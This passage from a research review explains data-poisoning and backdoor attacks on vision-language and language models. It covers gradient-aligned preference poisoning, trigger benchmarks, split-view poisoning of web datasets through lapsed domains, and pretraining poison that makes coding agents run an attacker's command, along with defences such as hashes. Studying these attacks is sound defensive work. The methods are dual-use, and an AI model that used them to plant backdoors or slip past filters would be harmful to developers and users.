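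Semantic Shield reduced ordinary retrieval performance by about two percentage points or less on COCO, but by six in one Flickr30k test. Both datasets are small and consist of photographs with fairly literal captions, which suits a method that looks for visible details. Ishmam and Thomas expect it to work less well on charts and abstract text, and note that an attacker could try to mislead the language model through the caption. They did not test it against ToxicTextCLIP, which came later. ToxicTextCLIP's false captions name an object that is missing from the picture, which Semantic Shield should detect, but the background they describe may still match.

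### Poison with correct preferences

Jian and Yang attack preference tuning, which comes after instruction tuning, with examples in which every word and label is true. They change only the pixels of the images, within the same limit as in Shadowcast. One poisoned example might show a green traffic light and ask what colour it is, with "green" as the preferred answer and "red" as the dispreferred one. After training on enough of these examples, the model calls red lights green.

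The DPO loss is the negative of the expression given earlier for preference tuning, so a training step on the green light raises the probability of "green" relative to "red" for that picture. The step changes weights that the model also uses for other pictures, and the pixels partly determine which weights change most. The attacker looks for pixels that cause the step to have the same effect for pictures of red lights.

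To find them, Jian and Yang define a target margin $\mathcal{T}$. For a collection of unaltered photographs of red lights, it is the average log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the attacker's answer, adjusted for length. It starts out positive, and the attacker wants it to be negative. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of $\mathcal{T}$, the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase it fastest, and let $g_p$ be the gradient of the DPO loss on the poison. Training moves the weights against $g_p$. With learning rate $\eta$, one step on the poison therefore changes the margin by about

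$$\Delta\mathcal{T} \approx -\eta\,\langle g_t, g_p\rangle$$

The more closely the two gradients point in the same direction, the more the step lowers the margin. The attacker adjusts the pixels over 200 rounds to maximise the cosine similarity between them:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{\langle g_t, g_p(\delta)\rangle}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p(\delta)\rVert} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

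A small extra penalty keeps the pixel changes $\delta$ hard to notice. Researchers had already used the approach, called gradient alignment, to poison image classifiers.

Shadowcast matches features instead of gradients. In the two-weight toy model of the dashboard lights, the two methods would be equivalent, because each weight changes in proportion to one feature. In a real VLM, the gradient also depends on the projector, the language model, the question and both answers, so an attacker using gradient alignment needs the whole model, not just its vision encoder.

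Jian and Yang then score every altered example by how much a training step on it should lower the margin, and keep those with the highest scores. They also derive a condition under which plain gradient descent must reverse the model's preference on average. Let $\bar\psi_p$ be the average score of the poison and $\bar\psi_c$ that of the clean data, and let $\kappa$ be a threshold that depends on the model and the length of training. If $\bar\psi_p$ is above the threshold and $\bar\psi_c$ below it, the ratio $\rho$ of poisoned to clean examples has to satisfy

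$$\rho > \frac{\kappa-\bar\psi_c}{\bar\psi_p-\kappa}$$

If, for illustration, the threshold is 1, the clean data scores 0 and the poison scores 51, the condition requires a poisoning rate above 2 per cent. If the clean data contains enough correct answers about red lights to lower its score to −1, the required rate doubles to 4 per cent. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the experiments used a different optimiser from the one in the proof, so it is better at explaining the trade-off than at predicting actual rates.

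### How it compares with false labels

The clean set had 12,283 preference pairs, so a ratio of 2 per cent means about 246 poisoned pairs and 5 per cent means about 614. The table shows Jian and Yang's results for Qwen3-VL-2B on 200 unaltered test pictures per task.

| Poison | Trump as Biden (2%) | Red car as blue (5%) | Red light as green (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Random pixel changes | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
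| Feature matching, as in Shadowcast | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Gradient alignment, examples picked at random | 74.2% | 59.5% | 91.8% |
| Gradient alignment, highest-scoring examples | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Swapped preference labels | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

The attack in the last row shows the model real red lights and marks "green" as the better answer. Anyone who checked those pairs would see the error. The attack with correct labels does about as well, slightly worse on two tasks and slightly better on the third. Most of its success comes from the pixel changes, and choosing the best examples adds five to seven percentage points.

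The headline figure of 98 per cent comes from the easiest of the three tasks. A language model judged the answers, but success rates based on Jian and Yang's own ratings differed by at most 2.5 points. The poisoned models still named the colour of green lights and blue cars correctly about 97 per cent of the time, and their scores on two standard VQA benchmarks barely changed.

The attack also worked on the junk-food task from Shadowcast. With 2 per cent poison, Qwen3-VL-2B described junk food as healthy in 97 per cent of tests, and the 8-billion-parameter version did so in 87 per cent. InternVL3.5-8B, from a different model family, did so in 48.5 per cent, rising to 73.5 per cent with more poison. The larger Qwen model was easier to mislead about cars and the smaller one about traffic lights, so size alone did not determine how vulnerable a model was.

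The clean data probably made the attack easier. It consisted of about 5,200 pairs of picture descriptions and 7,100 yes-or-no questions intended to stop models from inventing objects. Some descriptions may mention a red car, but few of the pairs would directly teach the model the colour of a traffic light. A preference set with many questions about colour would be a harder test for the attack.

### What the attacker has to know

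Jian and Yang assume that the attacker has the exact weights the developer starts preference tuning from. This is realistic for a team that adapts a public model with preference data from several sources. A company that tunes its own unreleased model would not be exposed in the same way.

To test how much the exact weights matter, Jian and Yang trained three other models on pictures altered for Qwen3-VL-2B. They compared each result with training on the same pairs with unaltered pictures. The pixel changes raised the success rate by 41 to 58.5 percentage points for traffic lights, but only by 12 to 20 for the other two tasks. An attacker without the target model's weights can still influence its answers, though much less reliably. The figures for Trump and Biden on the two InternVL models are hard to interpret because those models often refuse to identify people.

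Ordinary image processing gave uneven protection. When Jian and Yang randomly resized or cropped the poisoned pictures before training, the attack still succeeded about 90 per cent of the time for Trump and Biden with 3 per cent poison, and at a similar rate for traffic lights with 4 per cent. JPEG compression kept the success rate for cars low even with more poison, but the Trump and Biden attack and the traffic light attack still worked with more poisoned examples.

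Filters that flag images with unusual CLIP features did no better than chance in most tests. On the car and traffic-light tasks, the best filter caught under 5 per cent of the poison when it discarded 5 per cent of the data, and about 13 per cent when it discarded 10 per cent. The attack had optimised the pixels for their effect on the whole VLM, so poisoned images may still have ordinary CLIP features.

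## How often do the attacks succeed, and what does success depend on?

Most papers that introduce an attack test it with their own choice of data, trigger and questions, so their success rates are hard to compare. The benchmark *BackdoorVLM* tested twelve published attacks with the same training procedure. Three place the trigger in the question, five use the image (including Shadowcast, which has no trigger) and four use both.

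The benchmark's training data combined 20,000 clean examples with 200 poisoned ones (about 1 per cent), or 1,000 in some tests (about 5 per cent). The clean examples included captions, short question-answer pairs and longer dialogues. GPT-4o wrote new test questions about held-out photographs. The models trained were LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the vision encoder kept fixed in the main tests.

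### Results at 1 per cent poison

The table shows success rates when the trigger is present, with LLaVA first and Qwen second. "Added text" means the model ends a normal answer with a fixed phrase. "Unsafe reply" means it complies with a harmful request. In the concept swap, the model calls a car a banana, and in the hijack, it describes the Mona Lisa whatever the picture shows. A dash marks a combination the benchmark did not include.

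| Trigger | Refusal | Added text | Unsafe reply | Concept swap | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up word in the question | 100.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.7 / 100.0 | 73.0 / 77.5 | 98.4 / 99.0 |
| Small patch | 0.0 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 32.3 / 37.2 | 17.1 / 19.9 | 0.6 / 3.0 |
| Faint stripes over the picture | 0.0 / 14.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 34.6 | 25.1 / 23.4 | 8.6 / 4.5 |
| Second picture blended in | 97.3 / 64.3 | 93.5 / 29.9 | 95.4 / 69.0 | 70.2 / 36.3 | 93.8 / 72.2 |
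| Whole picture replaced | 99.9 / 94.9 | – | 99.7 / 100.0 | – | 98.9 / 79.1 |
| Made-up word and small patch | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.2 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 99.6 | 77.5 / 38.8 | 98.7 / 98.5 |

A single odd word is enough to trigger the attack for almost every target. Zhong and colleagues also found this when they poisoned 5 per cent of the training data for four models, and a fixed word at the start of the question worked in every test. When they used a less distinct trigger, rewriting the questions in the style of the Bible, the success rate fell to between 60 and 86 per cent.

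Image triggers vary much more in how well they work. The blended picture, a cartoon cat at 20 per cent opacity, works far better than the patch, a 30-by-30-pixel square of noise at a random position. *BackdoorVLM* attributes this to the blended picture's larger area. Area cannot be the only factor, because the stripes also cover the whole image but fail almost as badly as the patch. The blended picture is also much less reliable on Qwen than on LLaVA, so a result on one model is weak evidence about another.

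### Why five times the poison can matter so much

At 5 per cent poison, the patch that had never caused a refusal on LLaVA caused one in 99 per cent of tests, and its success with added text rose from 0 to 98 per cent. The stripes also reached 99 per cent for refusals. The models had needed more examples to learn the stripes, so the benchmark's explanation for their failure at 1 per cent, that VLMs are robust to this kind of pattern, cannot be right in general.

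The earlier toy model of a trigger shows how such a jump can happen. The model's preference for the attacker's answer is $b + wt$, which starts at −5, and that answer becomes the more likely one when the sum passes zero. Each pass over a poisoned example raises $w$ by at most $t$, which raises the sum by at most $t^2$ through the trigger. For a faint trigger with $t = 0.1$, 200 examples seen twice add at most 4, so the sum stays below zero as long as clean examples hold $b$ near −5. With 1,000 examples seen twice, the limit is 20, which is more than enough to pass zero. If the model always writes the more likely answer, the attack's success rate goes from about 0 to about 100 per cent, even though the underlying preference has grown steadily.

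Longer training has a similar effect. When *BackdoorVLM* kept the poison rate at 1 per cent but trained for up to five passes instead of two, the patch's success rose quickly for targets such as a fixed refusal. The patch stayed unreliable for targets that depend on the picture's content.

In *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper jump in a different kind of training, on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each token. They gave the teacher a backdoor that makes it refuse when a faint texture patch is present, then added pictures with the patch to the student's training set, which contained no written refusals. With LLaVA-1.5-7B as both teacher and student, the student never refused when up to 5 per cent of its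 training pictures had the patch. It refused in 4 per cent of tests when 7.5 per cent of the pictures had the patch, and in 99 per cent of tests when 10 per cent did.

The proposed explanation is a feedback loop. At first the student almost never writes the start of a refusal, so the teacher can rarely reinforce one. Once refusals become slightly more common, the teacher reinforces them and they quickly come to dominate the student's responses. The attacker here controls the teacher, which a data supplier cannot do, but the result suggests that tests at low poison rates or early in training could underestimate an attack.

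Results from a single run can also be misleading. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 7.5 per cent, Fu and colleagues report an average of 66.5 per cent over three runs with a standard deviation of 57.6, which is only possible if two runs reached nearly 100 per cent and the third stayed near zero. *BackdoorVLM* doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, so any of its results near such a threshold could have been very different in another run.

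### The same poison rate with opposite results

The 99 per cent success of the benchmark's patch seems to contradict the result of Zhong and colleagues, whose randomly placed white square succeeded in less than 3 per cent of tests on LLaVA-1.5, also with 5 per cent of the training data poisoned. Their training set was smaller, with 250 poisoned examples seen three times each, or 750 exposures, compared with 2,000 in the benchmark. Their square also had less than half the area of the benchmark's patch. They used a different fine-tuning method, LoRA, but the benchmark's patch succeeded with LoRA too.

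The patch's colour is a less likely cause. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), a dissertation that includes further tests of TrojVLM, reports that the attack remained effective with black, red, white and noise patches.

*ProjLens* (2026) provides more direct evidence on why small patches fail. The researchers trained only the projector of LLaVA-1.5-7B, using data that was 10 per cent poisoned. Noise over the whole picture caused a refusal in 92 per cent of tests, but a small patch did so in only 1.5 per cent. They then trained a small classifier to detect the trigger from the projector's output. It recognised 89 per cent of the pictures with noise all over and 11 per cent of those with the small patch. This suggests that the patch hardly changed what the language model received, as Zhong and colleagues had suspected. However, the classifier used an average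 over all parts of the picture, which makes a local change harder to detect.

### Swapping one concept for another

On LLaVA, the three text triggers produced the car-to-banana swap in 53 to 73 per cent of tests, compared with at least 98 per cent for every other target. Adding more poisoned data also helped less with the swap. At a 5 per cent poisoning rate, the patch succeeded 72 per cent of the time for the swap and 99 per cent for a refusal.

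At 1 per cent poison, LLaVA called a car a banana in 17.1 per cent of tests with the patch and 11.2 per cent without it, so the patch accounts for only about six percentage points. The model probably could barely detect the patch. If so, it would treat the poisoned and clean car pictures as one group with inconsistent answers, and it would lower its loss most by giving "banana" a probability equal to that answer's share of the group. It would then sometimes call a car a banana even without the patch. This does not happen with refusals, because the 200 poisoned answers are outnumbered by 20,000 normal ones.

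On LLaVA, the rate of unsafe replies was 32.3 per cent with the patch and 35.6 per cent for the original model, so the patch did not increase unsafe replies.

### When the trigger has two parts

Four of the attacks train the model with a text trigger and an image trigger together. *BackdoorVLM* tested each trigger alone. When the goal was to make LLaVA refuse to answer, the text trigger alone succeeded in 100 per cent of tests for all three attacks that could be used for this goal, and the image trigger alone never succeeded. Longer training did not change this for the simple pair of a word and an image patch. The dual-key attack was designed to prevent the model from relying on only one of the two triggers in this way.

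The image trigger contributed more when the target depended on the picture. In the concept swap on LLaVA, MABA's text trigger succeeded 48 per cent of the time alone and 63 per cent with the image trigger. The image trigger alone succeeded 8 per cent of the time.

The benchmark also tested that attack's remedy, which is to add normally answered examples containing only one of the triggers. This worked on LLaVA with VL-Trojan's optimised patch. The text alone then caused a refusal in 9 per cent of tests, and both triggers together did so in 99 per cent. With the plain noise patch, the remedy mostly weakened the backdoor, lowering the refusal rate to 79 per cent for the text alone and 82 per cent for both. The model barely detected the noise patch, so it could not learn to require both triggers.

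Robot models show the same imbalance. In *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark for models that turn images and instructions into movements, a text trigger alone worked better than text and image triggers combined.

In VQA, a two-part trigger can therefore have a high success rate even though an attacker who controls only the image cannot use it. If the backdoor depends on a made-up word in the question, the attacker has to be the user or control an application that writes part of the question. An attacker who controls only the image needs a trigger that works without the word, such as the blended picture, or a patch backed by more poisoned training examples.

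An attacker who has the model's weights and knows its text trigger can sometimes get around this by activating the backdoor through an image, though this requires far more access than posting a picture. The language model receives image patches in the same form as words, so Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Skin*, search for small pixel changes that make parts of a photograph resemble the trigger word to the language model. The question doesn't need to contain the trigger, and the training images don't need to have been poisoned. The researchers tested the method on eight models with text backdoors, using 100 ordinary photographs for each and at most 500 search steps. It worked for all 100 photographs on a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 model, for 83 and 48 on two small InternVL-3 models, for only 4 each on two others, and for none on the remaining three.

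### What the success rates measure

*BackdoorVLM* scores answers by matching text, so a refusal counts as a failed attack unless it uses the stock sentence. A reply counts as unsafe if it begins with "Sure, here is", whether or not anything harmful follows. These rules are easy to apply and repeat, but they measure whether the model learned the attacker's wording, which doesn't always correspond to harm.

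Other studies use a language model as judge. Fu and colleagues used one to recognise refusals in any wording and checked a sample by hand. The choice of measure can affect the reported success rate more than the number of poisoned examples does. On the captioning task where Tran and Nguyen measured 20.4 per cent success by similarity to a reference answer, increasing the poisoned examples from 1,000 to 3,000 raised the rate by only 0.1 points. Their automatic judge had already accepted every triggered answer, so the similarity measure probably kept the rate low.

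Test questions and images can also make an attack look stronger than it would be in use. For the concept swap, GPT-4o wrote the poisoned questions so that the answer would name the car, and the test also asks about cars. A real user may ask what colour the car is and get the answer "red", which contains no car name to swap. The test images also carry the same kind of trigger as the training images.

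*Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* uses a stricter test, with pictures and triggers that did not appear in training, and reports that success remains high. It also runs the test on an unpoisoned model. That model gave the attacker's output in at most 2 per cent of cases for three kinds of trigger but in 43 per cent for a fourth, so not all of the attack's success with the fourth kind can be attributed to the poison.

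A success rate of zero can also be misleading. In the *ProjLens* experiment with noise as the trigger, the backdoored model showed almost no sign of the backdoor on clean pictures, but the normalised probability it gave the refusal on those pictures had risen from 13 to 51 per cent. Counting answers misses this shift because the model still gives the normal answer.

### What poisoning costs in ordinary accuracy

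In the earlier refusal example, the fall in LLaVA's VQA score from 76.7 to 75.2 reflected the combined effect of the poisoned and clean training examples. Other results in *BackdoorVLM* suggest that the poison contributed little to the fall. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, LLaVA scored between 75.1 and 75.3 after every attack, including those that failed completely.

The captioning scores are even less informative. Qwen's score rose from 37.6 to about 138 after fine-tuning on the poisoned data, mainly because the model learned to write captions in the style that scores well. In *ProjLens*, accuracy on VQA rose from 57.9 to 66.7 per cent after poisoned training. A rise or a small fall in these scores is therefore poor evidence of how the poison itself affects accuracy.

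Zhong and colleagues offer a better comparison because their experiment includes a model trained without poisoned data. On one dataset, LLaVA scored 66.9 per cent without poison and between 66.4 and 68.4 per cent with each of eleven kinds of poison. Qwen2-VL-7B lost at most just under two points on the same dataset. A developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would probably not notice these backdoors.

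### Which parts of the model the developer trains

*BackdoorVLM* compared training methods on LLaVA, using the noise patch as the trigger and poisoning 5 per cent of the training data. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, when the trigger is present.

| Parts trained | Refusal | Added text | Concept swap | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder only | 99.8 | 86.8 | 41.4 | 85.6 |
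| Language model only | 99.6 | 91.6 | 64.0 | 45.7 |
| Language model and projector | 99.3 | 95.5 | 64.8 | 59.5 |
| All three | 99.9 | 100.0 | 77.1 | 98.4 |
| Language model and projector, with LoRA | 99.5 | 99.4 | 82.3 | 93.6 |
| All three, with LoRA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 21.1 | 99.9 |

The forced refusal works whichever parts of the model are trained, so a developer cannot prevent it by freezing part of the model. Training the vision encoder makes the hijack much easier, presumably because the encoder can learn to make the patch stand out. This matters for newer models such as Qwen3-VL, whose developers train the whole network. The concept swap depends on training the language model. Even the 21.1 per cent in the last row overstates the trigger's effect, because the model also made the swap in 12.8 per cent of tests without the trigger.

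For the language model and projector, LoRA made the backdoor more successful on every target. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for text-only models, found a much larger difference in the same direction, with an average success rate of 43.1 per cent under LoRA and 4.7 per cent when training updated all the weights. The paper suggests that LoRA concentrates learning in a small set of weights, where the poison has more influence. The evidence for VLMs is weaker, because *BackdoorVLM* did not tune the settings separately for each training method, and the methods may need different ones. If the effect is real, it may have contributed to the failure of the Shadowcast retest, which did not use LoRA.

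The same comparison included two training-level attacks and found lower success rates than their original papers reported. BadVision hijacked the model in 52.7 per cent of tests, whereas Liu and Zhang had reported over 99 per cent. The benchmark used its own target image and apparently the common noise patch instead of BadVision's optimised pattern, which may explain much of the gap. BadToken swapped the concepts in 25.7 per cent of tests with the trigger and 20.3 per cent without it, while the VQA score fell to about 65.

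### Model size

Larger models are not consistently harder or easier to poison. Zhong and colleagues' randomly placed square worked on Qwen2-VL-7B with one dataset but failed on the 2-billion-parameter version. In Fu and colleagues' distillation experiments, poisoning smaller Qwen and InternVL students also took a larger share of triggered pictures than poisoning students of the teacher's size. Those students differed in how well they matched the teacher as well as in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. In *PoisonForge*, model size had no significant relation to attack success.

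Success rates differ between model families, but the differences are hard to explain. *VisualTrap* (2025) attacks models that locate on-screen buttons to operate a computer. With 5 per cent of the training data poisoned, it succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B it succeeded only about 60 per cent of the time, but that model had no earlier training in locating objects, and the researchers trained it too briefly to find targets precisely even on clean screens.

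### Clean training after the poison

A developer may fine-tune a poisoned model again on clean data, perhaps without knowing about the backdoor. Zhong and colleagues briefly fine-tuned their poisoned model on 500 clean examples, and the backdoor remained, as the toy model would predict.

The more detailed figures come from robot models, which share much of a VLM's design but produce movements instead of answers. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) poisoned 1 per cent of the training data to plant a backdoor, which redirected a simulated robot arm in 86.4 per cent of trials. The backdoor still worked in 77.4 per cent of trials after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean data, and in 73.4 per cent after 5,000 steps. Over the 5,000 steps, the robot's success rate on ordinary tasks also fell from 95.2 to 90.2 per cent, so part of the backdoor's decline may just reflect a less capable model.

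Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on which part of the model holds it. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) assumes an attacker who releases a finished robot model. The attacker finds the parts whose weights change least during fine-tuning, then trains the backdoor into only those parts. After users fine-tuned the model on clean data, the attack succeeded in 95 and 92 per cent of trials in two simulated environments and 80 per cent on real robots. An earlier attack that did not choose the backdoor's location succeeded in between 32 and 39 per cent. An attacker who only supplies training data cannot choose the location in this way, so the earlier attack's lower rates may be closer to what planted examples would achieve.

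## How could poisoned pairs reach a real training set, and how many would be needed?

Most of the experiments so far start with the poisoned examples already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could add them.

### Web images that change after someone lists them

Publishers release many image-text datasets as lists of web addresses with a caption for each, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage them from distributing copies of the images. Each developer who uses such a dataset downloads the images from those addresses, so an image can change between the day the publisher compiles the list and the day a developer downloads it. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that uses this gap "split-view poisoning".

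An attacker can gain control of a listed picture by buying the web domain that hosts it after the previous owner lets the registration lapse. In 2022, lapsed domains hosted 0.71 per cent of the pictures in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million, and 1.51 per cent of those in COYO-700M. Only some of these domains were for sale, but Carlini and colleagues estimate that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of either dataset in 2023, which is about 40,000 pictures for LAION-400M. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had lapsed in the meantime.

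The attack only affects developers who download the pictures after the change. To count these downloads, the researchers bought several lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. They found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The attacker controls the picture but not its caption, which stays fixed in the list. Shadowcast as published won't work here because it needs new captions, but an attacker can look for existing captions that suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues tried this on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, and trained a CLIP model on it. The model then put a chosen photograph in the attacker's class in 60 per cent of tests. They did not build a VLM on the poisoned encoder, so the earlier doubts about whether a VLM would inherit the error apply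 here too.

A publisher can prevent the attack by adding a cryptographic hash of each picture to the list. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, so the download program can discard any picture that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, six datasets added hashes, including LAION-400M. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of their paper still lacked hashes.

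Checking hashes also loses a lot of data, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the 2018 version of Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless, which gives developers a reason to leave the option off. Looser fingerprints tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a picture to match one.

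### Edits timed before a snapshot

Other datasets use copies of a website that its operator makes regularly. Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but a copy made during those minutes keeps it permanently. Wikipedia copied its articles in a fixed order on a published schedule, so Carlini and colleagues could estimate, to within about an hour on average, when it would copy a given article.

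The researchers calculate from past edits that an attacker could have placed malicious changes in 6.5 per cent of the English articles in a copy of Wikipedia. The median for other languages was 8.2 per cent. The researchers made no edits, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried to change so many articles. The calculation is more convincing evidence that someone could alter a few chosen articles.

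Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or delay releasing each copy and apply any corrections trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the vulnerability, but the paper does not report any change to how Wikipedia copies articles.

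An attacker could use this route to control both the image and the text in a pair, since a Wikipedia editor can change a picture and its caption. However, the 6.5 per cent figure is for whole articles, and nobody has estimated how many altered pairs would end up in a VLM's training data.

An attacker may be able to poison training data through public discussion areas, where anyone can add text to someone else's page, without editing an article or owning a website. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) introduce a method for estimating how much of this text remains after a developer crawls and cleans the data, and conclude that it is a possible route into pretraining sets. Their work is about language models. A dataset of image-text pairs would be exposed in the same way only if it collected pictures that visitors had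 posted.

### Shared datasets and contributed preferences

Developers often assemble instruction-tuning data from files that other groups have published. Anyone who publishes such a file controls the image, the question and the answer, which is much more than a domain buyer controls. The hard part is getting developers to use the file. If they do, later mixtures may include it for years, as happened with LLaVA-1.5's data. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that coding agents could be attacked the same way, with poisoned datasets or model checkpoints making an agent run malicious code.

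Some developers also pay outside contractors to write fine-tuning data. Souly, Rando and colleagues note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor, but that researchers have studied this less than attacks through the public web.

The same applies to preference data, which developers can collect from contractors, users or public files. A reviewer could catch a contributor who marks wrong answers as better, but would probably miss one who uses Jian and Yang's altered pictures with correct labels. Jian and Yang assume that the developer accepts the poisoned pairs, and do not measure how likely that is.

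### Does the number of poisons matter, or their share?

Shadowcast succeeded with about 50 poisoned pairs and 3,500 clean ones. If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, the number of poisoned pairs has to grow with the training set. The table shows how many would be needed for LLaVA-1.5's instruction set and for the 2026 fine-tuning mixture of *LoopVL*, where the LLaVA-1.5 set makes up about 3.3 per cent of the tokens.

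| Clean training data | Share made up by 50 poisons | Poisons needed for the original share |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast experiment (3,500 pairs) | 1.4% | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (665,000 examples) | 0.0075% | about 9,500 |
| *LoopVL* mixture (16.81 billion tokens) | 0.00025% | about 290,000 |

The last row assumes the poisoned examples are as long as the average example in LLaVA-1.5's set. An attacker might plausibly contribute 50 examples to a mixture of that size, but 290,000 would be hard to add unnoticed.

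The strongest evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data comes from a study of text-only models by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave larger models proportionally more text, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

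The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The attack's success therefore depended very little on the poison's share of the data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to visual instruction tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the ordinary training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

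This fits the earlier toy model of a trigger, in which clean examples could not undo the link between the trigger and the attacker's answer. Truthful pictures of the attacked subject do counteract trigger-free poison, so a larger clean set should raise the number of poisoned pairs needed mainly if it contains more of those pictures.

In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor in small language models. They fine-tuned one model on examples of cheating in programming tasks, each with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. Trained on these examples alone, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to other questions about 7 per cent of the time, the same rate as before training. After they mixed in clean examples with an ordinary instruction,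 so that only 20 per cent of the examples were poisoned, the rate rose to 16 per cent when the model was given the grading-script instruction.

Their explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned examples cannot learn whether the unwanted behaviour goes with the task or the trigger, because the two always appear together. Clean examples show the task without the trigger, so the model learns to associate the behaviour with the trigger. In Ni and colleagues' driving experiments, clean scenes also tied the behaviour to the trigger but made the backdoor less reliable.

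### What the VLM experiments can and cannot separate

Most VLM experiments change both the number of poisoned examples and their share of the training data at the same time. *BackdoorVLM* raised the poison rate by adding poisoned examples to the same clean set, so either the larger number or the larger share could explain why its weak image triggers began to work at about 5 per cent. At the higher rate, the models performed more erratically on ordinary tasks, so adding more poison may make an attack easier to notice.

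*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) includes a similar test at lower rates. Three image triggers gave LLaVA-7B a backdoor when 1 per cent of its VQA training data was poisoned, but all three failed completely at 0.1 per cent. This experiment also used fewer poisoned examples at the lower rate, so it cannot show whether the number used at 1 per cent would still have worked in a larger set. Carlini and Terzis varied the amount of clean data separately, but only for CLIP, where the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

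### Backdoors that survive clean training

In their pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues measured a simple behaviour and did not test whether it would survive the training that turns a language model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, trying to give a command-line agent a backdoor that would make it download and run an attacker's program.

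The researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned. The most effective poison looked like ordinary technical writing, such as release notes or forum answers, and stated that the malicious command should be used with a certain kind of file path. After pretraining, each model went through clean instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The table gives the final results for requests containing such a path.

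| Model size | Prompts where any of 32 answers contained the command | Share of all answers containing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The 92.7 per cent figure is the share of prompts for which the command appears in at least one of 32 answers. This is a reasonable measure for an attacker who can wait while the same agent is used many times. The 50.9 per cent in the last column is more comparable to the ASR in most VLM studies, where a model answers each question once.

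Clean training after pretraining did not remove the backdoor. In the largest model, the 32-answer rate was 92.0 per cent after instruction tuning and 92.7 per cent at the end of training. All three models trained on the same amount of text and poison, so the increase with size is not simply due to larger models seeing more of either. However, the results varied a lot between runs. The middle model's rate ranged from 24 to 84 per cent over three runs.

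The training set also contained far more poison than in Souly and colleagues' study, about 500,000 documents at 0.1 per cent. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts with a different trigger, a less effective string of rare characters. In a single training run with the largest model, the 32-answer rate was 20.0 per cent at the full amount and 1.4 per cent with 2,500 poisoned documents. The smaller amount had almost no effect, although it was ten times the number of documents that had trained other models to write gibberish.

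The two studies are compatible, because the number of poisoned samples needed may stay roughly constant as a training set grows and still differ enormously between behaviours, triggers and training procedures. The figure of 250 is therefore a poor guide to how many poisoned image-text pairs a VLM would need.

### From text-only models to VLMs

A VLM usually starts with a language model already trained on web text, so poison in that text could give the VLM a backdoor before its developer adds any images. This is plausible for a trigger in the user's question, since Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor survived several kinds of clean training. They did not test whether it would survive image-text alignment and visual instruction tuning.

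Extrapolating to image triggers is harder because the vision encoder can weaken them. If a trigger phrase needs 250 examples, the hundredfold slowdown for a faint trigger in the toy model suggests that a faint patch could need tens of thousands of examples, even if the amount of clean data makes no difference.

It is also uncertain whether larger models are more vulnerable. They were in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but the largest had only 4 billion parameters, and the VLM studies have found no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability.

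### Has anyone poisoned a real VLM?

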